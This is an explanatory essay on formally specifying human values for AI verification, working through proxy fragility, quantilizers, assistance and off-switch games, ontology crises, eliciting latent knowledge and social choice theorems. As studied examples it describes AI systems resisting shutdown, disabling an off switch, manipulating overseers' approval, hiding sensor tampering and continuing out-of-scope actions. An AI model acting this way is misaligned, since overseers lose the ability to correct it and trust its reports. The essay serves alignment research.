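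For the board's budget, every way of spending the full £27 million is efficient. The worst of these is to spend it all on one item, which has a true value of √27, or about 5.20. A proxy of 1.01a + b + c includes all three items and weights them almost equally, but it lacks diminishing returns, so the system spends everything on treatment. This is worse than omitting the river, which left the town with 7.35. Still, such a proxy never leads to an inefficient state, such as one in which the system spends nothing. The system could reach the worst possible state only if that state were neither better in every respect nor worse in every respect than any other, and Cross and colleagues consider worlds with such a state possible but unnatural.

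These theorems show that catastrophic proxies exist, but not that training is likely to produce one. Estimating that likelihood would require knowing how probable each value function is after training. Training seems more likely to produce simple functions, which may make an isolated spike unlikely, but Cross and colleagues point out that a function's simplicity depends on the language used to describe it. Maier and colleagues are more pessimistic. They argue that under strong optimisation the proxy and the intended goal will plausibly be opposed by default, since the errors would have to meet narrow conditions for a better outcome.

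Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) explains why a narrow target needn't be an unlikely outcome. Very few ways of shaping metal produce a flying machine, but aeroplanes are common because engineers aim for them. This is a good reason not to infer the odds of disaster from the share of value functions that are bad, but it is less useful for a proof. A guarantee has to hold for every system that passes its check. If even one catastrophic value function can pass, the check can't be the basis for the guarantee without further evidence about what training produces.

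### Systems that already grasp human values

When Yudkowsky wrote in 2009, it was natural to imagine programmers listing human values by hand. Developers have since found that networks can learn complicated concepts from examples. In *Maverick Nannies and Danger Theses* (2015), Kaj Sotala still thought that human values were complex, but the complexity already worried him less because it seemed that a machine might learn human concepts without great difficulty.

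He was responding to Richard Loosemore, who had criticised a popular thought experiment in which an AI system is told to maximise human pleasure and puts everyone on a dopamine drip. Loosemore argued that a system that ignored so much context would have failed much earlier, on requests as simple as stacking blocks or turning off the lights. Today's language models largely support his argument. When asked what is wrong with a future that repeats a single pleasant experience forever, they give a sensible answer. People no longer have to write down every component of value themselves to give a machine a usable description of it.

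The usual reply is that a system can understand a goal without pursuing it. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) reports an August 2026 finding by the research organisation METR that OpenAI agents recognised an action as outside the intended scope and continued anyway. A better understanding of what people wanted would not have prevented this, because the agents already understood enough.

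Both sides have a point, because writing a goal down and getting a system to adopt it are separate problems. A model's understanding of human values is progress on writing the goal down, but it doesn't show that a system will adopt that goal. If a verifier used one model's understanding to check another system's plans, the judging model would still have to be right about any plans that lie in a thin spike.

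Sotala also defends a weaker claim than the one he gave up: human values are harder to learn and internalise than most other concepts. One possible reason is that values may have many degrees of freedom, so a system could show human-like values in every test and then, once it is far more capable, extend them to new situations in ways most people would reject. People may also rely on information that an outside observer lacks, such as emotional empathy, and their needs constrain how their values develop. In his example, people's appetite for meat slows the spread of concern for animals, and an AI system that doesn't eat would have no such appetite. He presents these reasons as possibilities, and on balance he expects that capable people who took the problem seriously could probably solve it.

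### Systems that stop short of the maximum

One answer to the argument is to limit how hard the system optimises, since the town loses nothing if the system stops at (9, 9, 9). Cross and colleagues recommend research on designs such as the quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016. A quantilizer chooses an action at random from the top proportion q of some ordinary range of actions, instead of always choosing the best one. If one ordinary action in a million is catastrophic and q is 1 in 100, the chance of choosing a catastrophic action is at most 1 in 10,000, even if the proxy ranks every catastrophic action at the top.

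Suppose each of the board's possible plans spends the same amount on treatment as on pipes, between nothing and £13.5 million each, and leaves the rest for the river. A plan chosen at random has an average true value of 8.36. Choosing at random from the half with the highest proxy scores raises this average to 8.78, but choosing from the top tenth lowers it to 8.26, and choosing from the top hundredth lowers it to 7.68. The plan with the highest proxy score has a true value of only 7.35. As with reward models, true value rises under mild optimisation and then falls as optimisation gets stronger, and the board can't find the best q without knowing the true values. The bound on catastrophic actions also weakens as choices accumulate, so a bound of 1 in 10,000 per choice guarantees nothing after 10,000 choices.

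In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) reach a similar conclusion from a more general model. They study fixed objectives that score outcomes without regard to how the system brings them about. They count a result as catastrophic if it falls below a threshold, which is set no higher than the best result a policy could achieve without any information about the world or the designer's goals. For example, an untrained robot will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless, whereas a superintelligent robot that optimises an arbitrary objective may rearrange the world beyond recognition.

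Under Marklund and colleagues' conditions, almost any such objective leads to catastrophe if the system is capable enough, unless the designer supplies an impractically large amount of information about the true goal. If the designer's message to the system has k bits, then k must be at least the mutual information between the true reward and the proxy, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. Complexity matters to the fragility argument because the more information a safe objective needs, the longer the message has to be. They also find that limiting capability by the right amount both prevents the catastrophe and produces valuable outcomes.

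A mild optimiser will miss some of the best plans, so competing developers may not want to adopt limits like these, and somebody could always remove them later. We can't tell from the theorems whether people will build systems that optimise without restraint.

### People whose values differ

No two members of the water board want exactly the same things. If every small difference in values were disastrous under optimisation, each member should regard a town designed to suit any other member as nearly worthless. Few people would think that of a town designed to suit their neighbours.

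Suppose one member agrees with the formula √a + √b + √c but another counts treatment double, so that she maximises 2√a + √b + √c. If she optimises her formula perfectly, she chooses the budget (18, 4.5, 4.5). By her colleague's formula this has a value of 8.49, less than 6 per cent below the maximum of 9. The proxy that weighted treatment only 1 per cent too heavily did far more damage because it had the wrong shape. The fragility of a specification therefore depends more on which errors it contains than on how many there are or how large they look.

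This comparison is only partly reassuring. People who disagree about politics or taste still share nearly all the values in Yudkowsky's examples. Almost nobody wants one moment repeated endlessly, or a universe without consciousness, so we can learn little from human disagreement about what happens when one of these values is missing. People also seldom get to pursue their values without limit, since laws, rivals and old age restrain them. History offers some evidence that the results can be grim when these restraints are weak.

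Großmann instead argues that human values don't define a single fixed target, because they vary between people, conflict with one another and change over time. AI systems may even change the values people later use to judge them. For instance, daily contact with AI may make people more willing to let it act on its own. If he is right, no specification can match human values exactly, and an acceptable one must allow some imprecision, or no outcome could ever satisfy two people at once.

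### Whether the argument covers every specification

The theorems support a narrower claim than that any specification of human values is fragile. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the loss arises because a fixed proxy omits something people value, the system can divert resources away from what is omitted, the omitted features can fall far enough for the loss to be large, and nobody interrupts the optimisation. Cross and colleagues don't assume an omission, but they still assume unlimited optimisation and an imperfect value function. These results therefore apply to a system that maximises a flawed specification over the whole world when nobody revises that specification. An example would be "Benefit humanity as much as possible" written as a utility function that contains a mistake.

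A verifier can instead check a threshold, for example that √a + √b is at least 6. The balanced budget of (9, 9, 9) passes, but so does (13.5, 13.5, 0), which a system might still choose for another reason, for example because its designers told it to minimise the cost of river maintenance. A threshold removes the pressure to go to extremes, which makes the bad outcome less likely but doesn't rule it out.

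The specification has to protect the river even if nobody on the board remembered to mention it. Designers could rule out only the worst outcomes, which people may be able to list more completely than everything they value. Or they could refer to what the board intends instead of listing what it wants. The river would then count because the board members would object to losing it.

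## "Do what the overseers intend" as a formal property

An indirect specification refers to people's intentions or values, or to a procedure for finding them, instead of listing them. For example, a lease can set the rent at "the market rate on 1 January" without stating a sum, and the clause works as long as surveyors can determine that rate. Similarly, an instruction to do whatever the water board intends can cover the river without mentioning it.

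Designers can turn this into a formula by naming the intention θ and requiring the system's behaviour to satisfy θ, whatever θ turns out to be. A verifier can use the formula only with a world model that contains θ and describes how θ affects things the system can observe, such as what the board members say and do. Treating the board as one person is simplest, since disagreement among many people is a separate problem.

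### One request, six readings

The board's intentions are one of several things the designers could refer to. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) distinguishes between instructions, expressed intentions, revealed preferences, informed preferences, interests and values.

Suppose the board tells the system, "Get the reservoir up to 90 per cent by June." The board fears a dry summer because it misread a forecast that predicts a wet one. In past years it dropped every restriction on water use as soon as residents complained. It keeps putting off the replacement of the town's lead pipes, although it knows the risks. Villagers downstream depend on the same river.

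| The system follows the board's … | What it does |
|---|---|
| Instructions | Fills the reservoir to 90 per cent, if necessary by cutting off the town for most of May |
| Expressed intentions | Fills it as far as it can while keeping the taps running |
| Revealed preferences | Starts to fill it and gives up at the first complaint, as the board always has |
| Informed preferences | Leaves it alone, because a board that had understood the forecast wouldn't pay for the pumping |
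| Interests | Leaves it alone and spends the money on replacing the lead pipes |
| Values | Also leaves more water in the river for the villagers, if the board believes it owes them that |

A system that does what the overseers intend belongs in the second row, where it faithfully carries out a mistake. Gabriel objects that intentions can be irrational, misinformed or harmful. The last three rows correct these faults, but each transfers some judgement from the board to whoever defines "informed", "interests" or "values". *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) argues that Gabriel's definition of values is too vague to put into practice. It proposes defining values as the criteria people use in choosing that aren't merely means to something else, because researchers can at least ask people about those.

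Revealed preferences, the third row, are based on behaviour, which is easy to record. But inferring a reward from behaviour is difficult, and people's choices may be misinformed or harmful. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) reports an emerging consensus that revealed preferences are not enough.

The rows also overlap. Gabriel points out that an intention may refer directly to preferences or values, as when someone asks for "what is best for everyone". The board intends a fair price, so a system can't follow that intention without knowing what the board considers fair.

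### Trying to do what somebody wants

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, gave the best-known definition of this target in 2018. A system A has "intent alignment" with a person H if A is trying to do what H wants it to do. The definition leaves out anything H wants but doesn't want A to do. *What term do people use for the definition of alignment*, a question on an online forum, gives the example of an employer who wants her parents to be well looked after but doesn't intend her employees to do it. Likewise, the board may want the town to have a good fire brigade without intending the water system to run one.

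The definition is about motives, so a system that orders the wrong disinfectant because it misunderstood the board is still intent-aligned. Better information would make it more useful but not more aligned. This is a sensible way to divide up research, but a verifier can't check motives in Dalrymple and colleagues' framework, where a specification scores only the system's policy. Two systems with the same policy get the same score, whatever each is trying to do, and a well-meaning but incompetent system fails. The definition also doesn't specify what "wants" means, so it fits more than one row of the table.

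"Trying" needs a mathematical definition before a verifier can check for it. The obvious candidate is that the system chooses whatever has the highest expected value according to θ, given its evidence about θ.

### The assistance game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, put this into a game between a human and a robot, which researchers now often call an assistance game. It consists of:

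- a set of states of the world, and a set of actions for each player;
- the probabilities of the next state, given the current state and both players' actions;
- a set Θ of possible values of θ, and a reward function R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) that depends on the state, both actions and θ;
- a prior, which is a probability distribution over the starting state and θ;
- a discount factor γ.

Both players receive the same reward and both know the prior, but only the human knows θ. The best pair of policies is the one with the highest expected total reward. The robot therefore benefits from learning about θ, and the human benefits from teaching the robot.

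Teaching a robot what to value can differ from doing the job well. In one of the paper's examples, a human and a robot make paperclips and staples. The human values a paperclip at θ and a staple at 1 − θ. She makes two items, then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.52. If she ignores the robot, she makes two paperclips, which are worth 1.04 to her. A robot that started with no idea of θ then concludes that she prefers paperclips and makes 90 of them, worth 46.8. If she instead makes one of each, she gives up 0.04, but a robot that takes this as a sign of near-indifference makes 50 of each, worth 50. A robot that assumes people always act as if unobserved will misread her choice.

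The game turns "do what the overseers intend" into a property that a verifier could in principle check, for example that the system's policy earns at least a certain expected reward, averaged over the possible values of θ. But the designers have to supply Θ, the reward function, the prior and a model of how the human behaves. If Θ contains every possible trade-off between cost and chlorine but the reward function has no term for the river, no amount of evidence will make the system account for the river, and the indirect specification will have the same omission as a direct one.

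### When it pays to ask

In *The Off-Switch Game*, the same researchers (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) used a smaller game to study whether such a system would let people stop it. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and let the human decide. Switching off is worth 0.

Suppose the water system is thinking of draining the pond in the park to top up the reservoir. It doesn't know whether the board is fond of the pond. It gives a probability of 0.6 that draining it is worth +2 to the board and 0.4 that it is worth −3. The overseer who speaks for the board knows which is true. The expected values are:

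- Acting at once: 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 3 = 0.
- Deferring to a faultless overseer, who allows the plan only if it is good: 0.6 × 2 = 1.2.
- Deferring to an overseer who makes the wrong decision 30 per cent of the time: 0.6 × 0.7 × 2 − 0.4 × 0.3 × 3 = 0.48.

The system does better by asking the overseer, even if she is fairly unreliable, because her answer depends on something the system doesn't know. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to a rational overseer is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the system thinks the action could turn out either good or bad.

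With an overseer who makes mistakes, the result depends on how confident the system is.

| System's probability that the plan is worth +2 | Acting at once | Deferring, faultless overseer | Deferring, overseer wrong 30% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0 | 1.2 | 0.48 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 1.6 | 0.94 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.4 |

The system acts without asking the unreliable overseer when it assigns a probability above 7/9, or about 0.78, to the plan being worth +2. If it is wrongly certain of this, it calculates an expected value of 2 for acting and 1.4 for deferring, so it drains the pond. If the true probability is 0.6, draining the pond is worth 0 on average, and asking would have been worth 0.48.

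Sometimes a system should ignore the human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. But a system with mistaken beliefs about its overseer will reason about her just as the car reasons about the toddler.

A flat 30 per cent error rate is also more pessimistic than the model they use, in which people mostly make mistakes when little is at stake. The overseer allows an action of value U with probability 1/(1 + e^(−U/β)), where a larger β means more mistakes. With β = 1, she allows the good plan 88 per cent of the time and the bad one only 5 per cent of the time. Deferring to her is then worth about 1.0, double the value calculated with the flat error rate, though both models of human error are plausible.

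If the system's belief about U follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the advantage of deferring over the next best option is

Δ = σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · P(C).

Here π(U) is the probability that the overseer allows an action of value U, π′ is the slope of π, and C is the event that she overrules the system's best guess. The second term is the loss the system would expect if she overruled it at random. The first term makes up for this loss when the system is uncertain and she tends to allow better actions more often.

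Designers can't simply make the system as uncertain as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that a system with more doubt than its evidence justifies produces less value, and that the loss is greater when it has more actions to choose from. Their game also assumes that the overseer's decision is the system's only source of information about U. If the system has other sources, they note, it may do best to disable the switch, gather the information, and then decide for itself.

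### When the system's beliefs are wrong

These theorems assume that the system's beliefs are correct. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows what can happen when they aren't. In its example, θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. A risky action is really worth 2 − 52θ, and a safe one is always worth 1. The human knows θ and can tell the system what to do. But with probability 0.1, a programmer has made a sign error, and the system scores the risky action as 2 + 52θ.

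The faulty system prefers the risky action for either value of θ, so nothing the human could tell it about θ would change its choice. In 5 per cent of runs, the error is present and θ is 1, which gives an outcome of −50. These runs lower the average outcome by 2.5, and no run can yield more than 2, so the human would be better off without the system. Giving her a shutdown command doesn't help, because the faulty system expects to do better by disobeying it. Carey adds that, with trivial changes to the example, a wrong prior causes the same problem.

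People want an off switch mainly for when something else has gone wrong, such as an ordinary programming error. But in the assistance game, the switch works only if the code that represents the overseers' intentions is right. Carey therefore recommends systems that obey a shutdown command under weaker assumptions, which means specifying deference itself.

More recent work lists the conditions in more detail. *Human Control* (2023) proves that a system in an assistance game shuts down when it should if four conditions hold. Two of them are that the human never asks for a shutdown without need and that the system knows what the human has observed. So the proof doesn't cover a case where an engineer at the treatment works smells something odd that no sensor has picked up. *The Veto Variable* (2026) also concludes that deference requires calibrated uncertainty about the goal and a model in which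 human interventions are sufficiently rational signals of that goal.

A verifier could catch Carey's sign error, because it evaluates the system's policy with its own world model instead of relying on the system's beliefs. But that world model must contain the right prior over the board's intentions and the right account of the board's mistakes. As Armstrong and Mindermann argue, behaviour alone can't show whether the account of the mistakes is right.

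### Finding the river in the machine's model

In the assistance game, the reward is a function of states that both players describe in the same way. A real board and a real machine may describe the world differently. Suppose the board intends the system to take no water from the river. The members think of the river and the groundwater as separate, but in the system's model water moves continuously through the gravel under the valley, so a well fifty metres from the bank slowly draws in river water. If the model has no boundary between groundwater and river, someone has to decide which of its quantities count as "the river" before a proof about the river can mean anything.

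People's intentions concern things in their own picture of the world, and the reference problem is how a specification can locate those things in the machine's picture. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) studied a version in which an agent replaces its model of the world with a better one. For example, programmers might define a temperature goal in terms of the movement of atoms. If the agent then adopts quantum physics, atoms are not basic objects in its new model and may not appear there at all.

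de Blanc's remedy is to translate between the models by matching their structure. He looks for a translation in each direction such that either model can stand in for the other. Translating a state, predicting the effect of an action there, and translating back should give nearly the same answer as predicting it directly, and both models should also predict similar sensor readings. A program then searches for the pair of translations with the smallest total mismatch.

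He tested this on an agent that wants to stand at the right end of a corridor. The agent believes the corridor has four places, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that there are five places. The best translation matched the new ends to the old ends and split the new middle place about equally between the two old inner places, so the agent still goes to the right end.

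That goal was easy to carry over. Suppose instead that the agent had wanted to stand in the third place from the left. The same translation gives the fourth of the five places the full value of 1 and the third only about 0.5, because the old third place and the new fourth place are both next to the right end. Someone who meant "third from the left" would not get what they wanted. In a corridor of four places, "third from the left" and "second from the right" are the same place, so nobody had to specify which one the goal meant. Similarly, the board had no reason to decide whether "river" included water in the gravel until someone drilled a well near the bank.

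de Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says that it is not computationally feasible for large models. An alternative is to define the goal through sensor readings, which mean the same to the agent before and after the change. He rejects this because the programmers care about the world outside, and an agent may find it easier to manipulate the readings.

John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, generalised the problem in *The Pointers Problem* (2020). He argues that people's values are functions of latent variables, things people infer rather than observe directly, such as trees, other people's happiness and the safety of water. People care about the actual state of these things, not just about believing that all is well. But the variables belong to a human model of the world, and some may correspond to nothing real, as in Wentworth's example of somebody who wants ghosts to be happy.

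A system that tries to help then faces a problem whichever model it plans with. Its plans may fail because of false beliefs in the human's model, while its own model may not define the things the human cares about. Asking people to rank outcomes doesn't avoid this problem. In another of his examples, a system shows people pictures of possible worlds, and they mark down the ones with mass graves in the news. The system may learn only that people prefer massacres to go unreported.

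One reply in the discussion below Wentworth's post is that the system shouldn't apply a fixed translation. People have often found that something they valued wasn't quite part of the real world, and the system could learn how they would want it to handle such discoveries. For the well by the river, it could explain the gravel to the board and ask what the board wants. This seems right where there is time to ask and the board can follow the explanation. The translation then becomes part of what the board intends, so the specification has to contain a model of how the board would decide.

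Wentworth has explored the idea that very different minds would settle on many of the same high-level concepts because the world has patterns worth summarising. Filan (2022) interviewed him about it in *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*. An alien, for example, could notice that examining one tree tells you about other trees. If the idea holds for "river" and "safe", those concepts will be much easier to locate in a machine's model. It seems less likely to hold for "fair price", which depends more on human customs than on patterns in nature.

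### Getting out what the machine knows

Even when a machine's model contains the right quantity, people may be unable to read it. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagine a model trained to predict what cameras and other sensors will show, and a planner that picks actions whose predicted footage looks good. Some of those actions tamper with the cameras. The prediction model must represent the tampering in some form to predict the footage correctly, but the footage looks fine. The problem is how to get that knowledge out of the model. *ARC's first technical report* (Alignment Research Center) identifies the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

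An obvious approach is to train the system to answer questions. Suppose the water board's engineers write 10,000 questions such as "Is the water at the school safe?" and establish each answer by testing the water. A system that reports what its model implies and a system that reports what the engineers would believe both get every answer right. *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* explains that training then gives no reason to prefer one to the other. If the engineers got a few answers wrong, the second system would score higher. The two systems give different answers only when the engineers are fooled, for example by a faulty sensor, which is when the board most needs the truth.

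If designers use such answers to define the predicate "safe", a verifier might prove G(safe) and the board might get a town where the engineers always believe the water is safe.

There is no general solution yet. EleutherAI's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a project page written a few years after the original report, says we still don't have surefire ways to understand what trained models believe. It describes the most common approach as some variation on asking the model what it thinks.

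The guaranteed safe approach can avoid part of this problem by having people write the world model, or at least audit it, so that its variables have meanings they already understand. But a model in human terms may predict less well, which is one side of Wentworth's dilemma. The loss of accuracy may be small for a reservoir and its pipes, and will probably be larger for a specification about the whole of society, where both the concepts and the predictions are harder.

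### Changing what the overseers want

In the assistance game, θ is fixed, but real intentions change, and the system can influence them. Suppose the specification requires the board to approve of each plan at the time the system carries it out. The probability that the board would approve of closing the public swimming pool is 0.2, but it rises to 0.9 after six months of reports that emphasize the pool's leaks. The system can meet the specification either by finding a plan that the board already wants or by persuading the board to want its plan. Großmann calls the resulting change in the goal "performative target shift".

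The effect can also appear in a single decision. The system that was wrongly certain about the pond expected 1.4 from asking the unreliable overseer and 2 from acting. If it can word its request so that she always says yes, it can expect 2 from asking as well, without touching the off switch, and there will be a record that it asked.

The designers can't ban all influence on what the board intends, because telling the board about a crack in the dam is also influence, and the board wants to know about the crack. They could judge every plan by what the board intended before the system said anything, but they would then have to keep using the board's earlier opinion even after it learned about the crack. They could use what the board would have intended without the system's influence, which requires modelling the town as if it had never had the system. Or they could require each plan to fit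 both the board's original intentions and its current ones. This would prevent a manipulated board from authorising a plan it would have rejected at the start, but it would also prevent a board that had honestly changed its mind from doing so.

Restricting how the system communicates might work better, for instance by having independent engineers write the reports. A verifier can check that the system sends its data only to those engineers, but not that their reports are fair. However, people have long experience of judging reports by other people.

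### Fixing the intention in advance

People can also revise their intentions after the fact, without any influence from the system. Großmann observes that an intention may mean an explicit instruction, a broader goal, an expected consequence, or an outcome the person would have endorsed. Unless people settle which of these counts before they know the outcome, they can later call almost any harm "unintended". He imagines an AI system that invented the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, in 2000. It might well have counted as aligned by the intentions and knowledge of the time. If Transformers later contributed to severe harm, the same system would count as misaligned under a test based on consequences.

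His remedy comes from negligence law, which judges an action by what people could have known at the time. He argues that alignment should likewise be relative to intentions or other targets that people fix in advance. A proof requires a fixed target anyway, since a verifier can't check a policy against a property that someone will choose later.

It is less clear what exactly the board should fix. Suppose the water treatment plant in the next town burns down. The hospital there has six hours of water left, and the system could send some through an old connecting pipe, but that would run down its own reservoir before a possible drought. Nobody on the board had considered such a case.

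If the board has fixed the text as "everyone in the town shall have enough safe water", it doesn't cover the neighbours. Depending on the formula, the system may be free to help them, or it may have to refuse because of a small risk to its own town. This specification is clear, but it loses the main advantage of an indirect one, which is to cover things that nobody remembered to mention.

The board could instead use a fixed model of its own judgement, trained on its past decisions. The model will give an answer about the fire, but the past decisions may not support it. Gabriel cites the philosopher Michael Bratman's view that intentions are parts of larger plans, which are typically partial and filled in as people go. If so, there may be no fact about what the board intended for a fire next door, and the model's answer would replace the board's decision instead of predicting its intention.

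The members' later account of what they intended may also depend on the outcome. If the system sends the water and a drought follows, they could sincerely say that they never meant it to give away the town's reserve, but if it refuses and patients die, they could just as sincerely say that any decent person would have known to help.

A procedure is probably the most defensible thing to fix in advance. The board could decide that the system acts alone only where the recorded intention clearly applies. Otherwise, the system would send the board a question with the engineers' data and follow a stated default until it gets an answer. An auditor can check afterwards whether the system followed the procedure, however the members feel about the result. But the choice of default matters a great deal. If the default is to change nothing until the board replies, and the members need a day to meet,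 the hospital will run out of water eighteen hours before they can answer.

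## "Benefit humanity" as a formal property

A water board can hold a meeting and answer a question, even if it needs a day to do so. Humanity has no board, so anyone who wants a system to benefit humanity has to decide what the phrase means before a verifier can check anything. It leaves at least four things open:

- Who counts. The townspeople do, but villagers downstream drink from the same river, and the people who live in the town in 2100 will inherit its pipes.
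- What counts as a benefit. Lower bills give people what they ask for, whereas removing lead makes them healthier even if they never notice.
- How gains and losses combine. A plan might save 10,000 households £10 a year each and leave one household without water.
- Over what period. Pumping an aquifer dry could benefit everyone for thirty years and nobody after that.

Economists and philosophers have most closely studied how to combine gains and losses, and they have proved that every method lacks some property people want.

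### Adding up utilities

Suppose three residents, Ann, Ben and Cora, have utility functions, and the board wants the policy with the highest total.

| | Replace the lead pipes | Cut everyone's bills |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 10 | 4 |
| Ben | 4 | 8 |
| Cora | 3 | 7 |
| Total | 17 | 19 |
| Total with Ann's numbers doubled | 27 | 23 |

Cutting bills wins by 19 to 17. But preferences determine a utility function only up to the choice of zero point and unit, so Ann's numbers represent her preferences just as well if we double them. The new pipes then win by 27 to 23, although nobody's preferences have changed.

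The designers could put everyone on the same scale by giving each person's worst option 0 and their best option 1. With only two policies, each policy's total is then the number of people who prefer it, so lower bills win by two to one even if Ann's children have lead poisoning and the others would save a pound. The scale also depends on the list of options. If the board adds a third policy that Ben and Cora would hate, the gap between the first two policies shrinks on their scales but not on Ann's, and the pipes can win again.

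The economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that society's utility function must be a weighted sum of the individual ones if three conditions hold: each person's preferences between lotteries satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, society's preferences do too, and society is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every person is. The theorem doesn't specify the weights, and choosing them is the same problem as choosing Ann's unit.

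One of its premises, the independence axiom, is also open to doubt. If Ann and Ben need the last tank of water equally badly, a sum with equal weights scores handing it to Ann the same as tossing a coin for it. Many people think the coin is fairer. The economist Peter Diamond pointed out in 1967 that a society that agrees with them violates the axiom.

### Voting on rankings

Rankings need no units, so the designers might prefer a vote. Suppose the three residents rank the possible sources of water like this:

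| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Reservoir | River | Borehole |
| Ben | River | Borehole | Reservoir |
| Cora | Borehole | Reservoir | River |

Ann and Cora prefer the reservoir to the river, Ann and Ben prefer the river to the borehole, and Ben and Cora prefer the borehole to the reservoir. The majority's preferences form a cycle, although each voter's own ranking is consistent.

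Other voting rules avoid the circle, but Kenneth Arrow proved around 1950 that they all have some comparable fault. If there are at least three options, no rule can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a complete and consistent social ranking while meeting three conditions. The conditions are that the social ranking places one option above another whenever everyone prefers it, that the social ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two, and that no single person's preferences always prevail.

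Arrow's theorem applies to rules that use only people's rankings of the options. In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, Eckersley (2019) therefore thinks that the theorem may not constrain AI systems, because they could perhaps compare how strongly different people feel. He is more worried about choices that affect who will exist.

### People who don't exist yet

Even a water board influences how many people will live in a town and how well they will live, because a second reservoir can supply a new suburb. Philosophers who study such choices have proved that some plausible principles can't all be true together, even if everyone's welfare is on a common scale. Eckersley presents one of these results, by Gustaf Arrhenius, in which four principles lead to a contradiction. Suppose that a town has 1,000 people at welfare level 90 and that a life at level 3 is only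 just worth living.

1. Raise the 1,000 people to level 91 and add a million people at level 1. The original residents gain and the new lives are worth living, so the result is no worse.
2. Put everyone at level 2 instead. Welfare is now equal and its total is almost twice as high, so this is no worse either. (Anyone who disagrees can start with more than a million extra people.)
3. Raise everyone to level 3. This is better for every person, so it is better.
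4. Compare this with the original town. A small town of flourishing people seems at least as good as any number of people whose lives are barely worth living.

Together, the steps imply that the original town is better than itself. Any objective that gives each population a single score must therefore reject at least one of these steps. Eckersley argues that learning the objective from people doesn't help, because a trained network that outputs a score has the same problem, and people's own judgements will be circular in the same way.

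A verifier needs only a line between acceptable and unacceptable outcomes, which avoids the contradiction as long as the line stays fixed. But if the rule only forbids changes that make the town worse, a system could take the first three steps one at a time and end up with a million people at level 3. As with the salmon and the water bills, the rule also has to compare each plan with what the town has already given up.

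Eckersley recommends that high-stakes systems use uncertain objectives. One kind leaves some pairs of outcomes unranked. He proves that when principles rank outcomes in a circle, at least two of the comparisons must be uncertain, because if only one were, the others would determine it. Another kind assigns probabilities to several complete rankings. Every complete ranking violates at least one of the n comparisons in a circle, so the probabilities of violating each comparison add up to at least 1, and the largest must be at least 1/n. With four comparisons, at least one principle has a 25 per cent chance or more of being violated, so the system cannot respect each principle with probability 0.9999.

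An uncertain objective also leaves open what the system should do. It could wait, ask, pick at random or look for a clearly better plan, but Eckersley doesn't consider any of these ideal.

### How reward models combine judgements

Developers of language models already combine many people's judgements, usually without choosing a voting rule. They train one reward model on everybody's comparisons, and the training method determines whose preferences prevail.

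Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, tested this method against two conditions from voting theory. Pareto optimality requires that if everyone prefers one output to another, the reward model ranks the preferred output higher. Pairwise majority consistency requires that if some ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, and the reward model can represent that ranking, training produces it. They prove that when the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features, Bradley–Terry training and a broad family of similar methods break both conditions.

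A simplified version of their proof shows how a reward model can overrule a unanimous preference. Suppose the board has three plans.

| Plan | Lead pipe replaced | Water tests per week |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 km | 2 |
| B | 2 km | 2 |
| C | 1 km | 1 |

Three quarters of the residents value each kilometre of new pipe at 1 and each weekly test at 2, so they rank the plans A, B, C. The others hate roadworks and don't care about tests, so they rank them C, B, A. So the residents split 75 to 25 on every pair of plans. The Bradley–Terry formula fits a split like this exactly when the two plans' scores differ by 1.1, but the three gaps can't all be 1.1, because the gap between A and C equals the other two combined. The best fit spaces the scores evenly, about 0.76 apart. Pipe lengths are evenly spaced too, so the reward model fits the data best by scoring plans on pipe length alone.

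Suppose a version of plan C has ten metres less pipe and one extra test every two years. Everyone prefers it to plan C, the majority because of the extra test and the minority because there is less pipe. But the reward model ranks it below plan C because it has less pipe. The model still ranks it lower if the residents' comparisons include this version and similar near-copies of A and B.

A reward model that can give any output any score doesn't have this fault. According to *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026), such a model's ranking matches the Borda count, a voting rule that gives an option one point for every option below it on each person's list. The Borda count respects unanimous preferences but can overrule a majority. Suppose three residents rank the options X, Y, Z and two rank them Y, Z, X. Y beats X by 7 points to 6, although three of the five residents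 prefer X. Without Z, which nobody ranks first, X wins by 3 to 2. Developers can therefore influence what their reward model favours by choosing which outputs to show the judges.

Ge and colleagues designed a better rule that satisfies both of their conditions even with fixed features, and *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) introduces a training algorithm that violates those conditions less often than Bradley–Terry does. These rules combine people's current judgements, but some writers would rather use the judgements people would make if they were better informed.

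### Extrapolating what people would want

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) is the best-known proposal of this kind. In its example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B, so in a reasonable sense Fred wants box B. Yudkowsky extends this idea to everyone. The system would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had spent longer growing up together. It would then act only where those wishes agree.

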